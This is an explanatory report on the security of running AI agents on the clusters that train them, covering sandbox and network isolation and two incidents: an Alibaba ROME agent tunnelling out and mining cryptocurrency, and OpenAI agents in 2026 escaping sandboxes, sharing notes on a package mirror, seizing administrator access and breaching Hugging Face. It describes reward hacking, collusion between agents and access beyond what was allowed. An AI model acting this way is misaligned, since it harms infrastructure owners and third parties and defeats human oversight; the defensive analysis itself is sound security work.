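# Security Risks of Running AI Agents on the Machines and Networks That Train Them

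## How agents are trained and what they share with the training machines

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models now use RL to train agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by issuing shell commands, editing files, browsing the web or writing and running code.

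Those commands have to run on a real machine. Other machines in the same organisation, or sometimes the same machine, store the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and update them as the scores come in. Training an agent therefore means running a lot of code that no person has read, written by a model whose behaviour is still changing, near some of an AI company's most valuable files. The danger depends largely on what the agent's code and the training system share.

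### The training loop

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba at the OSDI systems conference, divides the loop into rollout, reward and training. Five smaller steps are more useful for security purposes, and a coding task illustrates them. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such tasks in production.

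The loop begins on an inference server, a program that holds a copy of the model's current weights and generates text from them. The server reads a bug report, for example, and outputs a command, such as one that lists the files in a repository. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for the agent's code, runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to generate its next action. This repeats until the agent stops. Gao and colleagues count 30 to 50 turns on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. The record of a whole attempt is called a rollout.

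The next step is grading. At Amazon, the trainer (the software and chips that compute updates to the weights) extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a clean copy of the repository in a second sandbox, and runs the project's tests there. The result is converted to a number called the reward. Other tasks are graded by a fixed rule or by a second language model.

The trainer then updates the weights. Amazon's runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at one task and the algorithm compares them with each other. In the usual form of GRPO, attempt *i* receives the advantage

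*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. The update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in the others less likely. Suppose a group has eight attempts, of which one passes with a reward of 1 and seven fail with 0. The passing attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. A rare success pulls hard on the weights, and the formula contains nothing about how the agent achieved it.

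Finally, the new weights go back to the inference servers. For Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, this means transferring 61 GB. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator, a lightweight CPU process, that relays new weights while rollouts are still running, so a single rollout can contain actions from several successive versions of the model.

Only part of this work needs accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar chips:

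| Step | Hardware | What is present there |
|---|---|---|
| Generate an action | Accelerators | A full copy of the current weights |
| Execute it | Ordinary processors | Agent-written code, task files |
| Grade the rollout | Ordinary processors for tests and rules; accelerators for a model acting as judge | Tests, reference answers, the score |
| Update the weights | High-end accelerators with fast links between them | Weights, optimiser state, checkpoints |
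| Return the weights | A network, sometimes with a store in ordinary memory | A full copy of the new weights |

Agent-written code seldom needs an accelerator, so for most tasks it does not have to run on the machines that train the agent. It does need an accelerator when the agent has to run its own machine-learning work, and for those tasks *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points to commercial sandboxes with GPU support.

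### Host, network and supporting services

Agent code can share a host, a network or supporting services with the trainer. A host is one physical or virtual machine with its own operating system. Supporting services are used by many machines and include package mirrors (internal copies of public software libraries), file stores and job schedulers. Depending on the cluster, agent code and the trainer may share all three or only one.

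Five kinds of asset are at risk. An intruder could steal or alter the model's weights. By changing the grading code, they could control the reward and therefore what the model learns. They could use credentials to get into other machines, which security engineers call lateral movement. Compute is worth money, and was used for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during the training of Alibaba's ROME model. Access to other rollouts would let answers pass between attempts that are supposed to be independent.

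| Asset | Same host | Same network | Same supporting services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In memory and on local disk | Through inference servers and weight-transfer stores that accept the connection | Through a file store that also holds checkpoints |
| Grading code | In local files or a neighbouring process | In grading sandboxes that accept commands remotely | In shared repositories, caches and settings |
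| Credentials | In process settings, configuration files and the host's own cloud identity | From the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues credentials to machines | In tokens that many sandboxes hold in common |
| Compute | The host's processors and accelerators | Schedulers that accept jobs without authentication | A control plane that can start new workloads |
| Other rollouts | Every sandbox on the same kernel | Tool servers inside other sandboxes | Files that one rollout writes and another reads |

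Most entries under "same host" assume an escape, in which code gets out of its sandbox and reaches the machine underneath. The other entries often do not, because code inside an intact sandbox can still send ordinary requests to a service that answers them.

Academic groups with little hardware have reason to run agents and the trainer on one machine. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on a machine with eight B200 GPUs and 184 processor cores, which also ran the 128 agent environments involved in each update. Instead of containers, they used two Linux features, mount namespaces and chroot, which give each agent its own view of the file system. Set-up time fell to about a quarter of the container version's and storage to about 5%, with similar benchmark scores, and the separate 32-core container server was no longer needed. Yuan and colleagues describe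 the isolation as strong, but their main measurements cover performance and resource use. The agents and trainer share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw would expose everything in the first column of the table.

Amazon runs agents inside the training cluster but not on its GPU machines. In mid-October 2026, Yan and colleagues' service created sandboxes on the cluster's 378 CPU-only nodes. In a live check of an earlier version, they found that an unrelated workload on the same network could run commands inside agents' sandboxes. The sandboxes had rules against outgoing traffic but did not authenticate incoming requests. A workload with the same access to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and the reward. Every command now needs a token specific to its sandbox, and network rules limit who can connect.

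Inference servers need similar protection. Senghaas and colleagues added an endpoint to their server through which the orchestrator loads new weights. Such an endpoint is necessary when weights change during a run, but it needs either authentication or a network that sandboxes cannot reach.

Supporting services can connect networks that administrators believe to be separate. If a sandbox and a production machine have no route to each other but both reach the same package mirror, a flaw in the mirror can connect them. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes one container service used for both training and evaluation workloads. Many of those workloads used the same credential for the package mirror. Shared services can also fail from load alone. At Amazon, one evaluation created sandboxes so quickly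 that it disrupted the start of other teams' jobs.

### Two meanings of "co-located"

The word "co-located" has a different meaning in systems papers. *PlexRL* (2026) uses it for running generation and training on the same group of accelerators. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) likewise defines colocated deployment as one GPU cluster handling each stage in turn, swapping models in and out of GPU memory. It defines disaggregated deployment as giving each stage a fixed share of the GPUs and running the stages at the same time.

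Generation and training are both the developer's own software, and whether they share GPUs does not determine where the agent's commands execute. Gao and colleagues mention two systems, AWorld and DeepSWE, that keep generation and training together on GPUs but send agent environments to a separate cluster managed by Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. Most of Amazon's training runs instead use eight GPUs for training and another eight for generation, with agent code on the same cluster network as both. Amazon's design is the disaggregated one by the systems definition, but its agents may well share more with the trainer than agents in AWorld and DeepSWE do.

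Rollout and training can also be coupled in software. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, lists five frameworks that do this: SkyRL-Agent, VeRL-Tool, Agent Lightning, rLLM and GEM. In these frameworks, the code that starts sandboxes, passes on tool calls and collects results is a library inside the training program, though the sandboxes themselves may run elsewhere. This matters for security because the program that handles raw output from the agent's environment also holds the training job's privileges.

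### Why developers share machines

Much of this sharing is for convenience, because one program on one cluster is easier to start and debug than several services on several clusters. Gao and colleagues call veRL, slime and rLLM monolithic frameworks because they place all the stages on a single GPU cluster. That is how they are commonly used, but slime and veRL can also run generation and training on separate GPUs. *RolloutPipe* (2026) builds on a slime mode that does this, and *OrchestrRL* (2026) measured veRL with 32 GPUs for training and 40 for generation.

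Another reason to share GPUs between generation and training is to reduce idle time. When the two jobs have separate pools, each may wait for the other. *Rollplex* (2026) compared layouts with 32 GPUs each and found separate pools slower than shared ones on every dataset. In *CTRL* (2026), four H100 GPUs were active 83% of the time when split two and two, and 96% when both jobs ran on every GPU. These are good reasons for generation and training to share GPUs, but they give no reason to put agent-written code on the same machines.

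Gao and colleagues argue for splitting the stages because different kinds of work suit different hardware. Reading a long history of earlier turns needs computing power, while writing long answers needs memory bandwidth. In comparisons at equal cost, H800 GPUs took as little as 0.53 times as long as H20s to complete rollouts on a task of the first type, while H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as H800s on a task of the second type. Four GPUs reserved for a judge model averaged 7.4% utilisation. Moving the judge to a serverless platform, which allocates machines only while a request is running, freed GPUs for rollouts and reduced rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds. The full system, with environments on processor clusters, completed training steps 2.05 times as fast as an improved synchronous baseline and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL, an existing asynchronous system.

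Splitting the system across clusters adds a delay because the weights must be sent between them. Sending the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model took 157 seconds when all other work had to wait. Gao and colleagues cut the time other work had to wait to 9.6 seconds by overlapping the transfer with ongoing rollouts. Their method publishes the weights to an intermediate store, from which inference servers fetch them. Moving agents off the GPU machines in this way therefore puts a full copy of the weights in another place that can be reached over a network.

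Latency is a weaker reason than it seems for keeping environments close to the inference machines. An agent has to wait for each tool call, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the delays add up over dozens of calls. But with environments and inference in separate clusters, Gao and colleagues measured an average transfer overhead of 0.02 seconds per call and a maximum of 1.4 seconds. Fifty calls at the average add one second, while a training step on SWE-bench took 366 seconds in their profile.

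Separate CPU machines are also inexpensive compared with the GPUs. Yan and colleagues put sandbox costs at 1.7–4.0% of GPU costs. Amazon's team moved its sandboxes into the training cluster for practical reasons. It had first used a managed Amazon service outside the cluster, which at the time offered one sandbox size, no custom software images and a default limit of 1,000 concurrent sessions. One later group of runs needed up to 1,728 rollouts in progress at once.

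These papers rarely give security as a reason for or against sharing. Gao and colleagues call strong isolation essential because they worry about thousands of environments exhausting one another's disk quotas.

### Containers, virtual machines and control planes

Agent code is usually sandboxed in a container, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but those processes still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory and devices. Isolation therefore depends on the kernel and on the settings that restrict the requests a container can make to it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for securing agents on Kubernetes, concludes that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. The settings vary considerably. In Amazon's containers, agent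 code runs as the root user, with no seccomp profile (a filter on the requests a process can make to the kernel) and no user namespace (a feature that makes root inside the container an ordinary user outside it).

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. That program handles most requests, so less of the host's kernel is exposed, at a cost in speed for programs that make many such requests.

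A microVM goes further by running each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Agent code that takes over this kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor to escape. The hypervisor uses features built into the processor to keep virtual machines separate. *Tracekit Box* (2026) chose Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, because it has this hardware boundary, emulates very few devices, and starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. One commercial service starts a Firecracker microVM in under 200 milliseconds. Full virtual machines, such as those run with the QEMU emulator, use the same kind of boundary but emulate far more hardware, so they have more code that could contain a flaw. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that RL environments range from Firecracker to full QEMU machines, depending on how complex the task is. Zhang and colleagues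 mention QEMU for agents that operate a graphical desktop.

At Amazon, Yan and colleagues considered microVMs but kept ordinary containers. On their cloud machines, microVMs would have required either renting whole physical servers or running one virtual machine inside another, and gVisor only partly supported the packet filter behind their network rules. They say they do not claim to protect against a malicious co-tenant. Other developers have accepted the extra work. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports using one microVM per training task, more than 100,000 sandboxes over the project, and separate network domains for sandboxes and GPU work. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's platform, which also runs agent loops separately from GPU training jobs.

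These sandboxes need egress rules to control where network traffic may go. The rules govern traffic leaving a sandbox or cluster, often through a list of approved domains. How well they work depends on who can change them and whether they are in force. Amazon's rules sit inside each sandbox's network space, but a separate start-up container installs them and the agent's container cannot alter them. In a live check, Yan and colleagues tested six workloads labelled as having no outbound access. All six reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software installed the rule behind the label. The software now rejects the label unless it also installs the rule.

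Blocking outbound traffic can also disrupt training, which gives developers a reason to leave network access open. Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-correct patches through their graders, and 11 received a different verdict when outbound traffic was blocked than when it was allowed.

The control plane sits above the individual sandboxes and consists of the services that create, schedule and configure workloads. In Kubernetes, its central component is the API server, which enforces the boundary by checking who is making each request and what that identity may do. An identity with broad enough permissions can start a privileged workload on almost any machine in the cluster, which makes the quality of the sandbox irrelevant. Amazon's sandboxes therefore carry no Kubernetes credentials. The service that creates them can add and delete workloads in its own part of the cluster but cannot create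 network policies. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds an admission rule, a check that the API server applies to every change, to reject agents' attempts to modify the control plane's own area.

### An agent in training as a tenant

Cloud providers have run strangers' code on shared hardware for many years, and most of that code does not try to leave its sandbox. An agent in training differs in several ways, one of which is that its work includes exploring its surroundings. A coding agent inspects files, tests network connections and tries another approach when the first fails. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its earlier models had stopped when they met a sandbox restriction, but that a new long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

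Training then rewards any method that earns a high score, including methods the task's designers did not intend. Using such an unintended method is called reward hacking. In mild cases it stays inside the task. For example, an agent at Amazon used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. OpenAI's technical report describes a more serious case, in which an agent had to give a social-media post a particular timestamp but its interface had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, used them to gain root access for itself and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that such probing of the environment and infrastructure became more frequent over one training run.

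This is to be expected under GRPO. If a task is broken or nearly impossible, most attempts in a group fail, and one that succeeds by tampering with its environment receives the large advantage computed above. The volume of attempts makes such discoveries likely. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. Even if only half of them held rollouts and the rest were for grading, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any one rollout would occur once or twice. If that action earns a reward, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it, whereas a rare fault in ordinary software does not become more common after it occurs. A security test of last week's model is therefore limited evidence about this week's.

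An agent in training also tends to lack the protections around a released product. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often run without production safeguards such as safety classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. Adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. Although this comparison comes from one type of evaluation and from the company whose agents were involved, it suggests that a released product's behaviour is a poor guide to what its sandbox had to withstand during training.

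## Unauthorised mining and tunnelling during the training of Alibaba's ROME

ROME is an open model from Alibaba for coding and other multi-step tasks. According to the team that built it, an agent in the training system probed Alibaba's internal network, opened a connection to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency on GPUs. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), came out in December 2025 and was revised in January 2026. It mostly covers training methods and benchmark results, and describes the incident in a few paragraphs of a section on safety data. The incident drew little attention until March 2026, when Alexander Long, chief executive of the AI research firm Pluralis, posted the passage on X. News coverage followed, including The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

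### The alerts

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured egress rule or an intruder. An intruder was a reasonable guess, since criminals had mined on Alibaba's servers before. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes one such operation, which the security firm Trend Micro discovered.

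But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its rollout records and found that the unexplained traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The episode logs showed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic. *Let It Flow* reports that no task prompt had requested these actions and the tasks did not require them.

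In the episode the team found most striking, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is the standard protocol for encrypted remote login. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine makes the connection, and the outside machine can then send traffic back through it. Rules that block incoming connections do not stop this, because the connection starts from inside. The team writes that the agent established and used the tunnel, so any outbound rules evidently allowed it. The team does not mention theft of weights or credentials, although such a tunnel could have carried either.

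The agent also used GPU capacity for mining. This took computing power away from training, raised costs and, in the team's view, created legal and reputational risks.

### ROLL, ROCK and iFlow CLI

The same paper describes the three systems behind ROME, including ROLL, which does the training. ROLL assigns text generation, interaction with environments, scoring and weight updates to separate groups of workers under one controller. According to Alibaba's *ROLL* documentation, it distributes the work with Ray, an open-source framework for running programs across many machines. ROLL can also start with all GPUs generating rollouts, switch some to training when enough rollouts have finished, then return them to generation. A "training server" may therefore spend much of its time on inference.

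ROCK runs the sandboxes, up to tens of thousands at once. A central service called Admin decides which sandboxes to create and where to put them, and a Worker process on each machine runs them and manages the local hardware. A proxy called Rocklet handles communication between the agent software and the sandboxes, and controls the sandboxes' outbound network access. According to *Let It Flow*, each task has its own sandbox so that a crash or damaged files in one cannot affect other tasks on the same machine, and each sandbox has its own network policy to limit what a misbehaving agent can do.

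iFlow CLI is the agent framework, the software that turns a model into an agent by assembling its prompts, running its tools and returning the results. It can check tool calls before and after they run, for example to intercept a destructive command. During training, a proxy inside ROCK collects the agent's requests to the model and forwards them to ROLL's inference workers. Even a correctly configured sandbox therefore has an indirect route to a service running on GPUs.

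### Where the isolation could have failed

If ROCK's network policies had been strict and in force, a sandbox could not have probed the internal network or opened a tunnel to an arbitrary address. The policies may have been loose, perhaps because many coding tasks download packages, or not in force at all, like the missing outbound rule at Amazon. Some traffic may have bypassed the proxy. The agent may have escaped its sandbox, so that the sandbox's rules no longer applied. The paper describes the system as it stood at publication and does not date the alerts, so the team may also have added some of these controls later. The team's statement that the behaviour fell "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" is consistent with all of these explanations.

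The mining raises a further question, because agent code seldom needs a GPU. ROME's lead author, Weixun Wang, also worked on the system of Gao and colleagues, which keeps environments off the GPU machines, but *Let It Flow* leaves open whether the GPUs used for mining belonged to sandboxes or to training hosts, and the answer determines what went wrong:

| Where the GPUs were | What had to fail, besides egress control | What would prevent a repeat |
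|---|---|---|
| In sandboxes that had GPUs for machine-learning tasks | Nothing; the agent already had access | Limits on how sandboxes use their GPUs |
| On hosts that ran both sandboxes and training jobs | The sandbox itself, or a setting that exposed the host's GPUs to it | Separate hosts for agent code |
| On training hosts elsewhere in the cluster | Access control on the internal network | Separate networks and authentication between services |

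The team's wording suggests that the incident happened on the training hosts. The alerts came from "training servers", and the mining was "diverting compute away from training". But a company might call every machine in an RL project a training server, and mining on a sandbox's GPU could also be described as diverting compute, since the trainer cannot use that GPU. If the sandboxes had their own GPUs, the incident was a failure of egress control and monitoring, and separating the sandboxes from the training hosts would not have prevented it.

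The team says it statistically analysed logs from the entire dataset, but it does not say how many episodes there were, how long the mining lasted, or whether the firewall blocked any of the traffic or only reported it. OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 compromise of its own systems is far more detailed.

### Why the firewall raised the first alert

The team writes that its first signal came from security monitoring, not training curves. Training curves mostly track rewards and losses, which mining need not affect. An agent that fixes a bug passes the same tests whether or not it also starts a miner.

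The team filtered rollouts before using them as training data. Rules removed malformed tool calls, a language model judged whether the solution addressed the problem, and another run in a sandbox confirmed that it worked. These checks assessed the quality of the solution. Human experts also considered safety, but they examined only a sample, and only after the rollouts had ended.

ROCK's proxy was in a better position to catch the traffic as it happened. However, a proxy only checks traffic that passes through it and doesn't flag traffic that its policy allows, so it could not have revealed a policy that was too loose. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had its own rules and checked traffic from the servers regardless of which program had sent it or how the team had configured ROCK.

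Mining is also one of the easier kinds of misuse to detect from outside. Miners usually connect to a pool, a service that divides the work among many machines and shares the proceeds, so they produce recognisable traffic. Alibaba Cloud's Security Center has alerts for communication with mining pools and can block it. These tools exist because of criminals like those in ITPro's report, who tried to uninstall the security software on the servers they had taken over. An agent with root access could do the same on its own host but could not switch off a firewall elsewhere on the network.

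The firewall could identify the servers but not the cause, which the team found only because it had kept detailed records of each rollout. A firewall of this kind might also have missed less obvious misuse, such as an agent reading grading code from an internal file store, because the traffic would have looked normal and never left the cluster.

### Doubts about the account

The evidence that the agent caused the traffic is that the firewall times match the rollouts, along with the tool calls recorded in the logs. The timing is weak evidence by itself because a busy training system runs code almost constantly. The tool calls are much stronger, but the team has not published them.

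Readers of the paper have suggested that an intruder or an employee did the mining, or that the team misread its logs. A malicious file in one of the tasks could also have caused it. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories, and an agent that installed a compromised package could have started a miner without choosing to. The logs would still show the agent making the tool call. The team later included malicious files and vulnerable dependencies among the threats in its tests of agents' security, so it was aware of this route, but its account of the incident does not rule it out.

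A miner needs a wallet address to receive payment, and a reverse tunnel needs an outside machine that accepts the connection. An intruder would have had both ready, so these two details could largely settle whether an intruder was responsible. The team has disclosed neither the wallet, if there was one, nor the owner of the outside machine.

It is also unclear which model was responsible. The team refers to RL optimisation and RL traces, which suggests it was ROME. But the passage is in the part of the paper about preparing data, and it begins with the team generating rollouts for that purpose. Other models, including Claude and a large Qwen coding model, produced many of ROME's training examples by working in sandboxes. If one of them did the mining, ROME's own RL training did not cause it, though the risk to the infrastructure would have been the same.

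News reports went further than the paper about motive. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. That would make the incident an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful resources. The team wrote only that the behaviours were "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", and did not explain the term. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* more cautiously called the trigger for the mining unclear and suggested that ROME's training data may have included material on the subject. An employee of Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reportedly found that the passage about the incident looked machine-written while most of the paper did not. Researchers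 often use language models to polish their prose, so this is weak evidence about whether the events took place, but it is a reason not to read too much into the word "instrumental".

In March 2026 an account on X called FutureLab2025 posted what appeared to be a statement from the developers. The name resembles that of Alibaba's Future Living Lab, which Alibaba's *ROLL Team* page lists as one of the two groups behind ROLL, though this does not prove who runs the account. The post differs from the paper on almost every important point:

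| | Technical report | Post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Did not call for tunnelling or mining | A security audit of unusual processor use on a server |
| Mining | Diverted GPU capacity from training | A simulated miner, which the model started to create a suspicious process |
| Extent | Repeated violations in several runs | One event |
| Location | Outside the intended sandbox, with a tunnel to an outside address | Inside a strictly isolated sandbox, with no outside effects |
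| Detection | Firewall alerts that the team first attributed to other causes | Immediate detection by safety monitoring |

The post offers a plausible and fairly ordinary reason for the mining. A model that has to investigate a suspicious process might well create one if it cannot find one. The post may describe only one of the episodes in the paper. But it does not mention the tunnel, and a tunnel to an outside address is hard to reconcile with a strictly isolated sandbox. The paper is the better source on this point because it is more detailed and the team had little to gain by inventing a failure of its own security. The paper is good evidence that agent activity got past the intended network controls, but much weaker evidence that the agent wanted money or computing power.

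### The team's response

The response described in *Let It Flow* was mainly to change the training data. The team sorted the problems it had found into three groups: harmful actions, failure to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people cannot trust or audit. It then collected, bought and generated examples of each.

The team also built a red-teaming system that tested a model by adding hazards to ordinary tasks through the prompt, the files in a repository or the tools available to the agent. In one example, a code-editing task gives the agent a reason to change protected system files, because that is the quickest way to finish. The team produced example solutions that avoided the hazards and used them in later training.

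Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* and Live Science both reported that the researchers had also tightened restrictions on the model, but the paper's account of the response describes no change to the firewall, ROCK's network policies or the placement of GPUs. SC Media wrongly dated the alerts to 3–7 March, more than two months after the paper describing them had come out.

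Training a model to avoid such actions can make them rarer, but the team's account gives no rate of violations before or after. ROME's training used more than a million recorded attempts, enough for even very rare violations to recur. Such training also can't affect rollouts that a developer has already collected, including any from other models, so only the sandbox and the network around it can guard against violations in those.

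## How OpenAI's agents took over part of its research cluster in 2026

Alibaba did not say which boundary failed in its incident, but OpenAI identified a failed boundary at nearly every step of its own. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing used a shared package mirror to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then took control of the mirror and later became administrators of a research cluster. Along the way, they also broke into Hugging Face. That break-in received most of the press coverage, but the events inside OpenAI matter more for the security of training systems. The main source for those events is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

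### One mirror for training and evaluation

OpenAI ran agent code for both training and evaluation in a container service that gave each run its own container. Agents could get a command line, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages. OpenAI set the network rules separately. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a cache with central rules about what it could fetch.

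OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, inside the research environment. Sandboxes requested packages from Artifactory, which downloaded them from the public registries. This reduced direct contact with outside sites and made the runs more reliable.

Artifactory thus had internet access that the sandboxes lacked, and only its own restrictions kept agents from using that access. Many workloads also shared a login by design. This was convenient for a login meant only for downloading public software, but it also let agents write files.

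In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed part of the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They point out that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent installing a package could see traces of other agents installing packages in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated from its own.

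### Notes between agents

The earliest file on this server that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents in Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent's sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried to get the documents through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror.

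Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the mirror found such notes and began adding their own. The shared credential already let them write there, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. This broke the separation between rollouts, which the containers enforced but the mirror did not.

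By 26 May agents also had internet access. Partly with the help of information in the notes, they got Artifactory to contact outside sites for them, and the mirror's limit on where it would send requests failed to stop this. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused WebCache, which was meant to give agents controlled access to web content but also passed on requests that created things on other people's sites. The agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform.

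Accounts differ on whether the first of these models was in training. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, reported that OpenAI began testing the model on 7 May. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) drew on the same talk and noted that the speakers called this a training run and mentioned a reward signal. OpenAI's technical report also places the events of 8 and 12 May in training runs. The difference matters because training could have reinforced the habit of asking other agents for answers.

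On 11 June, according to Willison, OpenAI started training another model, which it described as highly persistent. This model had access to the same mirror and could read what earlier models had left there, including their notes. It was never meant for release, and it drove most of the later activity. OpenAI confirms that its agents trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

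### Administrator access and a repair that lasted two days

On 26 June, agents took over the mirror during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. They used a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials to turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. The agents created their own administrator accounts, and by 29 June they were running commands on the server that supplied software to both training and evaluation workloads.

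The agents' traffic grew until Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt server early on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. According to Axios, OpenAI believed it had solved the problem.

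The new limits seemed to work at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent reached a public website through the mirror. By that afternoon, agents had set up a new message board in another part of Artifactory.

The repair had removed one flaw and the rebuild had erased the notes, but sandboxes could still reach the mirror and the mirror could still reach the internet, which was what had made the flaw so useful. Removing the shared credential did not stop agents from communicating either. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent could post to the new board with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July.

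### Root on the sandbox's virtual machine

On 9 July an agent working on ExploitGym gained root access to the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same later that night. Both had broken out of their sandboxes, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either got past the hypervisor beneath the virtual machine.

The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Its root access to the virtual machine did not let it override them. It instead reached the internet through Artifactory, which it was allowed to contact. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because agents had already reached the internet the day before without leaving their sandboxes.

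OpenAI's first public statement described this differently. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. That version suggests better separation between machines would have been enough to contain them. The later technical report identifies flaws in Artifactory as the main route out, and Artifactory needed connections to both the internet and the sandboxes to do its job.

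Also from 9 July, agents tampered with the mirror's cache of container images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. They got Artifactory to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a related benchmark. The check that should have tied the image's name to its contents failed. The agent wanted its own evaluation target to run the false image, but any workload that requested the trusted one could have received it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any workload had used the false image.

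### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 10 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing system to run code on 41 of its production workers, gain administrator-level access to a connected cluster and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI at first said the agents wanted the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents could already produce the required answers and mainly wanted to know how the automated grader worked. The agents believed the grader would check whether they had found each answer in the intended way, but OpenAI's version did not.

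### 19 July

The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster began on 13 July, when agents compromised the mirror again. They exploited another unknown flaw to run code on Artifactory and copy the key it used to sign administrator credentials. The key remained usable for six days. A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen password because its holder can make new credentials that the server accepts as genuine, so deleting accounts does not lock an intruder out.

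OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows how much happened between the first alert and the decision to stop the evaluations:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents take tokens from a compromised worker's file system and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the worker node that hosts part of Artifactory |
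| 16:35 | Agents start a privileged workload in the cluster; a second one soon mounts a copy of a node's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:00 | An agent takes control of connection points in the evaluation that other agents are using |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned challenge in the intended way |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |

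The technical report describes two separate lines of activity. In one, agents exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel that had recently become public. Artifactory ran in containers on worker nodes, the machines of a Kubernetes cluster, and one node's kernel had the flaw. Because containers share the kernel of the node they run on, agents were able to use the flaw to escape an Artifactory container and become root on the node. From there they moved to other machines. OpenAI could in principle have patched the flaw.

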